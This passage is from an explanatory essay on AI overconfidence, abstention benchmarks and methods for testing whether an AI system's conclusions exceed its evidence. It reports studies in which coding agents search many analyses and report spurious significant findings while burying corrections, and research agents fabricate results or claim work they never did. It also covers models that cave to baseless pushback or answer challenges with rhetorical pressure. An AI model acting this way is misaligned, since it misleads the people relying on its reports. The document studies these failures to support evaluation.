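One group of features, active by default, pushed the model towards saying that it couldn't answer. Another group responded to familiar names and suppressed the first. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name switched off the default features and the model answered basketball. The default features stayed on for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

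A similar error can occur without any intervention. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. They think the model recognized Karpathy's name, which suppressed the answer "I don't know", even though it couldn't recall any of his papers.

This is evidence that a model can have something like a sense of knowing, but only in the sense that an internal signal helps determine whether it answers. Researchers can observe this signal and alter it to change the answer. In the Karpathy case, though, the signal seems to track whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model has learned the fact. The evidence comes from a few examples in one older model, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains GPT-5.6 Sol's review of *Doctor Fry*.

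*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from models' behaviour. The models had more trouble recognizing their limits on familiar subjects than on invented ones. The researchers attribute this to an "illusion of knowledge" triggered by familiar names. If so, tests with invented terms are too easy, because a model that declines to discuss an invented disease may still make up side effects for a familiar drug.

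*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. Gemini 3.6 Flash's different responses to "does it exist?" and "what does it mean?" suggest the same. A model can therefore bluff because its internal signal is wrong or because its answer doesn't reflect a correct signal, and these problems would need different remedies.

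A model's assessment of its own expertise can also change when its knowledge doesn't. In the role-playing experiments in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered as an expert, as a layman, or as people of different races, genders and ages. Their stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes about those people, while their accuracy stayed the same.

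The models changed their stated confidence to suit the character they were playing but still answered from their own level of knowledge, so the confidence no longer matched the knowledge behind the answers. Playing a part doesn't justify this mismatch, because a layman should sound less sure than an expert but should also get more questions wrong. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the common practice of opening a prompt with "You are an expert in...", since it may raise the confidence a user sees without improving the answers.

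### The price of abstaining

A model that abstains more will make fewer errors, but it will also withhold some right answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark that accounts for both effects. Models answer factual questions without searching the web. A right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstaining scores zero.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports results on the benchmark's public questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. Given that score, and since it declined only about 2% of the questions, it must have got a little under 78% right and a little over 20% wrong.

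If the two models knew the same facts, the nearly unchanged net score would mean that Mythos 5.1's extra answers were right about half the time. Someone who wanted a best guess would welcome them, but someone who planned to act on the answers without checking would be better off with the abstentions.

Artificial Analysis's own results show the same pattern in the Fable versions. In the table, the share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the net score. The figures are rounded, so small differences are approximate.

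| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a net score of 43 and later gave Fable 5.1 the same score. The tie depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, Fable 5.1 would lead by two points. If each wrong answer lost five points, Fable 5 would score -45 per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 would score -53, both worse than a model that never answered.

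Fable 5.2 seems to have improved mainly by knowing more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier version. Yet Fable 5.2 got more right on the harder version than Fable 5.1 had on the easier one, and it has the highest net score of any model.

Fable 5.2 does much worse on another of the company's measures, the "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Fable 5.2's rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%, while two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. When Fable 5.2 doesn't know something, it still usually gives an answer, whereas those Gemini 4 models almost never do.

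That doesn't prove that the Gemini 4 models are better at recognizing what they know. A model could get a rate of zero by declining every question, and the next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. The net score also rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so even a model that judged its chances perfectly would give some wrong answers. The rate is closer to a measure of the criterion than of sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, evaluators could make the Gemini 4 models answer the questions they declined. If the models got nearly all of those wrong, they had recognized the limits of their knowledge, but if they got many right, they had mostly been cautious.

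## How do evaluators check whether a conclusion goes beyond its evidence?

Suppose a charity gives an AI system the records of a job-training programme and asks whether the programme raised earnings. Nobody knows the true answer, so an evaluator cannot mark the system's answer right or wrong, but she can test whether the records support it. She can alter the records, object without giving a reason, ask for the opposite conclusion, or remove any effect from the data and run the analysis again.

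A conclusion that fails these tests can still be true. But if the system would have reported higher earnings whatever the records contained, its report gives the charity no reason to believe that earnings rose.

### Changing the evidence

The evaluator runs the system on the original evidence and on a version with one fact changed. The system fails if its conclusion stays the same after a relevant change or shifts after an irrelevant one. Removing an X-ray and editing the outputs that Mythos 5 saw are both tests of this kind. Anthropic ran a similar test by showing each output to a separate copy of the model.

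If a conclusion stays the same after an evaluator removes some of the evidence, the system hasn't necessarily failed, because the remaining evidence may be enough to support it. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how much the conclusion ought to change. She also has to hide the removal from the system. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave random subsets of a dataset to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run their own code. At first the description of the data still gave the original figures, and the agents spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile those figures with the subset they had.

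Memory is another problem, since a model may already know the published conclusion. In one of the group's tests, which used data from a famous 1994 paper on the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the paper in 18.7% of its runs. When the researchers disguised the names, dates and scales and repeated the test, the results barely changed, so memory probably didn't explain them.

### How far each result should move a model

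Judging whether a conclusion changes by the right amount is harder, because people can rarely say how strong a real piece of evidence is. Igoe, Grand and colleagues addressed this problem in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), using a benchmark of 96,000 episodes drawn from published biology.

Each episode opens with a hypothesis, for example that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model then receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant. After each result, it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers withhold the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly and use it for scoring. Half of the hypotheses turn out to be supported.

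The weight that a model gives to result number $k$ is the change in its log odds:

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's stated probability after $k$ results. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so $w_k$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model implicitly used. A model that goes from 20% to 50% has moved from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds, which means it treated the result as four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A model that goes from 50% to 80% gave its result the same weight. Igoe and colleagues express weights in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so both weights are about 6 decibans.

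To check whether the weights were the right size, the researchers grouped the results by weight and looked at how often the hypotheses were supported. Suppose a model multiplies its odds by 10 after certain results. The odds that these hypotheses are supported should then be 10 times as high as in cases where the model started from a similar probability and hardly changed it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without written reasoning, they would be only about 1.35 times as high, which means its updates were about eight times too large on the logarithmic scale.

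Every model overreacted to some extent, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on the benchmark came closest to the right size of update, overshooting only slightly. Models also misjudged relevance. On the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements, although the biologists who ranked the evidence considered the summaries only indirectly relevant.

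Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could partly tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones, with discrimination scores of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were no better than if they had said 50% every time, because the probabilities they gave were too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, which is misleading because a model that gives a hypothesis a 10% chance is 90% confident that it is false.

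The benchmark's design may have contributed to the low probabilities. The researchers deliberately balanced supported and unsupported hypotheses, but a model that wasn't told this might reasonably treat most guesses about a drug and a gene as probably wrong. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. A low starting point can't explain the overreaction, though, because the researchers compared updates that began from similar probabilities.

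Some of the group's checks don't need a held-back experiment. In one, a model should give the same probability when it sees the same results in a different order. In another, the weight it gives a supporting result and a matched contrary one shown together should equal the sum of the weights it gives them separately. Qwen3 without reasoning missed that sum by an average of 7.5 decibans, a factor of more than five in the odds. One trained version had the best Brier score in the study but gave more extra weight to whatever it saw first than the other trained versions did. An evaluator could run both checks on the charity's records without knowing whether the training worked.

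### Pressure without evidence

An objection without reasons is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer, or 9 to 1 odds, and users object to wrong answers twice as often as to right ones. The first objection should lower the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If the same user repeats it three more times, the odds should hardly change, because someone who objected once would probably do so again whether or not the answer was right. A model that halved its odds each time would end at 9 to 16, or 36%, and drop an answer it had good reason to keep.

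Evaluators record a model's answer, then disagree for several turns without adding facts, to see whether the answer changes. The University of Arizona's *Study* (2026), a press release about a paper in *Scientific Reports*, describes such conversations with seven models. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm false statements that the researchers kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven changed their answers more easily on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so their final answer depended on when the conversation stopped.

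None of those models is newer than early 2025, and DeepSeek-R1's ranking as the most persuadable is doubtful because it was mostly due to frequent sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. A researcher writing in Stuff (2026) describes a similar test about films and novels, in which Claude resisted falsehoods best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The researcher warns that models may respond differently to pressure about scientific or health claims, where the facts are less settled.

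A model that never revised its answers would get a perfect score on these tests. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated diagnoses of plants in photographs. Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, less often than either of the others, although it was among the least accurate. A model can also argue harder when fairly challenged. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study in which 244 management consultants questioned AI analyses and the models responded with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering.

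Evaluators need to mix baseless objections with valid corrections, and give credit only to a model that resists the objections and accepts the corrections. In the Arizona study, four of the seven models corrected their errors every time they had a second chance, but this is encouraging only if they didn't change their right answers just as readily.

In data analysis, an instruction about what to find can push an agent to go beyond its evidence. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents test a hypothesis under neutral and biased instructions. When the prompt gave the agents a prior view, they chose different methods but reached similar estimates and verdicts. When it told them to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of one agent's verdicts that were supportive rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed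 essentially the same. The instruction contained no evidence about the hypothesis, so the rise reflected a change only in how the agent interpreted its results.

### Asking for the opposite case

An evaluator can give the same evidence to two separate copies of a model and ask one to argue for the conclusion and the other against it. If the evidence favours one side, the copy arguing the other side should have to ignore results, stretch definitions or admit that its case is weak. If both arguments are equally sound, this suggests that the evidence doesn't settle the question and that any confident answer goes too far.

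*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) had coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Some agents had a persona that favoured immigration, and others had one that opposed it. Agents with opposite personas supported opposite conclusions, using analyses that contained no major methodological errors.

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found that immigration significantly reduced support, while 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found that it significantly increased support. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

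The newer models may simply be harder to steer with an assigned opinion, which is consistent with what Alizadeh and colleagues found about prior views. That wouldn't mean their conclusions are sound, as GPT-6-Luna's results on data with no effect show.

The method can also make good evidence look weak, because a skilled advocate can make a plausible case for almost anything. The evaluator learns more from how the second copy had to treat the evidence to make its case than from how convincing its argument sounds.

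### Data with no real effect

An evaluator can create data with no effect by shuffling the list of who attended the training and leaving everything else unchanged. Any remaining link between training and earnings is due to chance. She makes many shuffled datasets, runs the system on each, and counts how often it reports a finding. McKay and colleagues used the same logic when they found a "code" in *War and Peace*.

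Suppose an AI analyst reports a finding whenever a result is significant at the 5% level. If it commits to one specification, meaning one choice of outcome, group and method, it will report a finding in about 5 of 100 shuffled datasets. If it tries five independent specifications and reports any that succeeds, its chance of finding nothing in a dataset is $0.95^5$, or 77%. Its chance of reporting a finding is therefore

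$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 22.6\%$$

or about 23 datasets in 100.

As with the researcher who ran twenty tests, this rate limits how strongly a finding on the real data can support a conclusion. The finding's likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.226, or 4.4, compared with 20 for a single specification.

The evaluator needs many shuffled datasets. With 100, an analyst who used one specification would report ten or more findings only about 3% of the time, so a count of 23 would show that the analyst had tried several. With only 20, an analyst who used one specification would report three or more findings about 8% of the time, and one who tried five would report fewer than three about 14% of the time. The evaluator then couldn't be sure from a count of two or three whether the analyst had tried one specification or five.

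The different ways an analyst tries to analyse the same data usually overlap, so they produce fewer false findings than independent attempts would. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed the effect. Over ten rounds, each model could revise how it adjusted for other variables, and it saw the result each time. Ten independent attempts would produce a false finding 40% of the time, but the models reported one in only 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments, depending on the model.

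When the models had to fix each method before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. The researchers then applied the same methods to the complete data and kept the most significant result, and the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The rate had therefore fallen because of when the models had to fix their methods, not because the methods were better.

### Coding agents with more freedom

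Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents far more choice. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured at 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the method. They were prompted to report one "compelling, defensible finding".

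The table shows how often each agent reported a significant result. The last column is the highest possible likelihood ratio of such a report, which is 1 divided by that share.

| Agent | Reported a significant result | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1.02 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 1.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 1.85 |

A report from GPT-6-Luna that an effect is significant is therefore almost no evidence that the effect is real. The model also reported significant effects in data from three published economics studies in which the researchers had made sure the treatment had no effect, so a quirk of the simulated data doesn't explain the result.

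The individual analyses were technically sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' own programs on new datasets that contained no real effect, the programs found significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The agents went wrong by choosing an analysis after seeing which one gave an impressive result.

The prompt encouraged the agents to search, but it also asked them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. An agent that did both prominently would be hard to call overconfident. But depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of the reports with a significant finding opened without giving any concrete reason to doubt it.

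In one task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor wants to publish one result with a p-value of 0.031 and suppress 11 other experiments. A result's p-value is the strictest significance level it meets. If all 12 experiments are independent and there are no real effects, there is a 31% chance that at least one will produce a p-value that low. The agents knew the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and the result's p-value is well above it.

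GPT-6.1-Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, using a median of 312 to 378 tests by their own count. But no agent reported the corrected p-value as its finding, and only 7% to 25% of reports with a significant finding mentioned it in the opening.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring the selection directly by resetting the agent and rerunning it on many random subsets of the data. An agent that chose its analysis without regard to the result should choose it about equally often whether or not it gives a good result on the subset. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the subsets where the result looked at least as strong as before, but in only 0.3% of the others. Using this difference to raise the reported p-value cut false findings from 98% to about 5%.

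The researchers used between 240 and 3,000 reruns to correct each agent's analysis, but the correction misses some real effects. When they added an effect that a planned test would detect 79% of the time, the corrected analysis detected it in about half the datasets.

### Comparing real answers with answers to noise

A system that always answered "no effect" would pass the shuffling test, so evaluators must also compare its answers on real and shuffled data. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The model answered 100 times on the original data and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled, using a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The runs also included changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as irrelevant columns or an opening statement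 that the answer was surely yes.

The researchers accepted a "yes" only if the average score on the real data was reliably above 50 and the two sets of scores overlapped by less than 20%. Five datasets passed both tests and five failed both. The remaining dataset, about class sizes in schools, averaged 55.8 but failed the overlap test at 28%. A dataset about mortgages had a lower average, 53.5, but passed because its overlap was only 10%, so the average alone would have made the less trustworthy conclusion look stronger.

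Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" was poorly supported in 6 of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent leaned towards "no" on average, so the main danger is relying on a single run, which could produce a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets.

Asking the agent how stable its conclusion was didn't help much. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the true rate at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

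Shuffling every column also destroys ordinary relationships, such as the one between age and income. A model might detect that the data look odd and draw more cautious conclusions than usual. Shuffling only the treatment, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with two of their three published studies, avoids this problem.

### Unsupported findings in complete research projects

Some research agents plan experiments, run them and write the paper. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews earlier studies of how such agents misreport their work. One study found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Another attributed most of 114 failures to work that the agents claimed but never did, or to numbers that contradicted the agents' records. An evaluator who has the logs can detect both faults by comparing the logs with the paper.

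Selective reporting is harder to detect because every number may be genuine. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test of how a system chooses among five candidate results per project. If it keeps choosing candidates with inflated test scores even when other evidence contradicts those scores, it is selecting for a favourable result.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code and model calls from two projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story. The agents began with marketable claims and abandoned them for negative results, although seven of the 11 people asked had expected them to cherry-pick. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early, and negative conclusions can also be unjustified.

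Two projects are too few to establish a rate, but the contrast with the employment data suggests that the request matters. One of Gunsilius and colleagues' own results also suggests this. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the most statistically compelling finding in the minimum-wage data, it explicitly refused to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 attempts, yet the same model reported significant results in 74% of the simulated datasets that contained no effect.

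### Grading one claim at a time

A long report can mix sound and unsound conclusions, so evaluators often split it into separate claims. For each claim, a grader finds the evidence the report relies on and decides whether that evidence supports the claim, supports only a weaker version, contradicts the claim or is irrelevant to it. Suppose a report concludes that a charity's training raised earnings because the charity's records show that trainees earned more than other applicants. If the trainees chose to enrol, they may have been more motivated from the start, so the records support only the weaker claim that trainees earned more.

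The share of supported claims can be a poor summary of a report. A report with 19 accurate statements about the data and one unsupported headline scores 95%, even though the charity will act on the headline. Graders should therefore weight claims by importance. Claim-by-claim grading also can't detect what a report leaves out. If an agent ran 300 tests and accurately described only one, a grader who saw only the report would find nothing wrong with it.

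### Summaries that go further than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared the conclusions of 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- replacing a statement about a specific or quantified group with one about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective"
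- changing the past tense, which describes what happened in a study, to the present
- turning a description of results into a recommendation

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Instruction to be accurate |
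|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have backfired, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this.

They also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad conclusions. That figure is a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than a ratio of percentages. For example, the odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries as in the abstracts. With the simple request, 89% of its summaries contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts,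 which is less than five times as high.

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that an abstract's wording is a narrow standard. Scientists write abstracts cautiously and then interpret their results more broadly in the discussion section, and readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. Comparing a summary with the abstract detects any departure from its wording, but doesn't distinguish an exaggeration from a reasonable inference.

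The objection is convincing for some of the examples. In one original, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer than no surgery among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated", which few readers would take differently.

In a more serious example, a trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other treatments. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The trial's conclusion was about blood sugar, not safety, and a doctor could act on the model's unsupported safety claim.

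Neutral rewording can't explain the whole pattern either, because it should narrow conclusions about as often as it broadens them. Claude 2, an older model, came close to an even split, broadening 10 of 200 abstracts and narrowing 13. Llama 3.3 70B broadened 71 of 100 and narrowed 2. The pattern therefore reflects a real tendency to broaden conclusions, though the percentages overstate how often it would mislead anyone. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Grawitch tried the three prompts on later versions of ChatGPT and Claude and didn't reliably see the problem, but used only one article.

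### Graders who reward assured prose

All these methods depend on a grader, who may mistake a confident tone for evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training may favor confident, widely applicable answers over hedged or precise ones. A grader with the same preference would score an overconfident report higher than a careful one.

An evaluator can measure graders' preference for assured prose by writing two versions of a report with identical claims and evidence, one assured and one plain. If the assured version gets higher marks, the difference comes from the style.

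AI graders can also judge individual analyses fairly but miss a pattern across them. GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses of the minimum-wage data to be methodologically sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 checked its verdicts. Each analysis may well have been defensible. But GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis more often in subsets where the result looked at least as strong as before (12.6%) than in subsets where it didn't (7.2%). A reviewer who sees one analysis at a time can't detect that difference.

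Blinding removes some of the cues that mislead graders. The evaluator can hide which model wrote a report and whether the data were real or shuffled, and can have every report rewritten in the same plain style. Rewriting may remove a hedge that mattered, so someone has to check that the claims are unchanged. Blinding would have helped Järviniemi and colleagues, who already knew that the maintainer was real when they looked for bad arguments.

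In a separate evidence review, one grader reads only the evidence and writes down the strongest conclusion it supports before seeing the report. A second grader then compares that conclusion with the report's. Because the first grader hasn't read the report, its wording can't sway her. But she needs the full record of what the system tried, or she will miss the same omissions as any other reader.

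Human spot checks show how far an automatic grader can be trusted, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If a person checks 60 verdicts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 5%. If the grader passes 95% of reports, a random sample of 60 will include only about three that it failed, so the evaluator should sample passes and failures separately. More than one person should judge the difficult cases.

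### An account that anyone could recompute

Evaluators can sometimes check a conclusion without judging the reasoning behind it. The US National Security Agency supplied "seed" numbers for elliptic-curve cryptography in a standard adopted in 2000 and never explained where they came from. Some people suspected a backdoor. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a clock.

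Anyone can check this explanation of the seeds by running the generator from the stated starting point and comparing the output with the seeds. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result, as he reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026). The check matters because a neat explanation of old, unexplained numbers would normally be suspect, especially after a search through many possible generators and starting times.

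The length of the search doesn't weaken this evidence much. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even a trillion (about $2^{40}$) attempts would have only about a 1 in $2^{120}$ chance of matching a given seed by accident. The charity can't rerun its trainees' lives in the same way, so it has to rely on the indirect tests.

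## Why do people believe a confident but wrong AI system?

Few users can check an AI system's conclusion by recomputing it or rerunning the analysis on shuffled data. They usually have only the answer, so they judge it largely by how it sounds, as they would a person's answer.

Judging whether someone knows a subject by how fluently they speak works fairly well with people, because those who don't know it tend to hesitate, say little, avoid technical terms and contradict themselves when questioned. Suppose 80% of people who know an answer reply fluently and in detail, but only 20% of those who don't. A fluent reply then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a 50% chance that the speaker knows the answer to 80%. A language model replies fluently and in detail almost every time, right or wrong, so its fluency has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A listener who applies the ratio she learned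 from people will be 80% confident in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

People rely less on answers that sound hesitant. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% with "I'm sure it's" and 100% with "I know it's". Even when it began with "I would answer it's", which contains no claim of certainty, they relied on it 68% of the time. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but chance can't explain a range this wide.

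### Longer explanations are more convincing

A model's explanation often doesn't help readers judge whether its answer is right. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people each read a model's responses to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the default explanations, people were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models in the study, including GPT-3.5. On the multiple-choice questions, people who thought they knew the subject well did not do reliably better than the others.

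People also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated its score. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones.

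The researchers then varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But long explanations didn't reliably change how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination scores averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Graders who reward assured prose may be making the same mistake of trusting an answer more because of how it is written.

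*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations and visible inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

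### Advice that was wrong by design

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, and could always decline to answer.

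Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details rarely mentioned online, so the model nearly always got them wrong. At different times it said the ship had a boar, a crocodile and a wolf on it, when the ship actually has a sea monster or griffin.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with AI declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran a second experiment with saved answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people with AI declined 3%.

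The last three experiments also varied whether people had money at stake. For some participants, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. The third experiment asked people how confident they were, the fourth reminded them of the payment before every question, and the fifth displayed the AI's advice automatically.

| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
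|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer: third experiment | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Declined to answer: fourth | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Declined to answer: fifth | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Right answers: third experiment | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Right answers: fourth | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Right answers: fifth | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across these three experiments, AI advice cut the share of right answers without stakes by two thirds, from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI therefore did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, which would only have replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers.

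Most people seem to have copied the advice. One of the 18 saved answers, a green turtle, counted as right, and a second, white football shirts with blue trim, was close enough that a scorer might have accepted "white". Someone who copied every answer would have got between 6% and 11% right, and the actual accuracy falls in that range.

In the third experiment, people without AI or stakes had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% right. With AI, their average confidence rose to 75.9 and they got 10% right, so they were overconfident by about 66 points.

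Putting money at stake helped a little. In the fourth experiment, people with access to AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it wasn't. With money at stake, they also got more answers right in all three experiments, but still far fewer than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline more often and that AI advice would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence that it did.

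One suggested explanation is that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, but the confidence ratings allow a simpler one. With these stakes, people can expect to gain money by answering if they are more than 50% confident. People with both AI advice and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed. Their threshold may not have changed, and a penalty for errors does little to deter people who are sure they're right. The ratings can't settle which explanation is right, because people gave them after answering, and answering may have made them more confident.

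The researchers deliberately chose wrong advice, so good answers from the AI can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". But the results don't show that trusting the AI was foolish, because participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, and someone used to such assistants might reasonably be 76% confident in an answer from one.

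The results also can't show how often AI advice misleads people in everyday use, where it is usually better than the advice tested. Sun and colleagues, whose models were mostly right, found that advice improved people's accuracy but raised their confidence more. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether advice that is usually correct would reduce how often people admit ignorance by as much.

### Allan Brooks's mathematical theory

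The film experiments tested single answers. In a long conversation, a user can also supply his own ideas and get them back in a more impressive form.

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation from August 2025, reconstructs the conversation from the transcript, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

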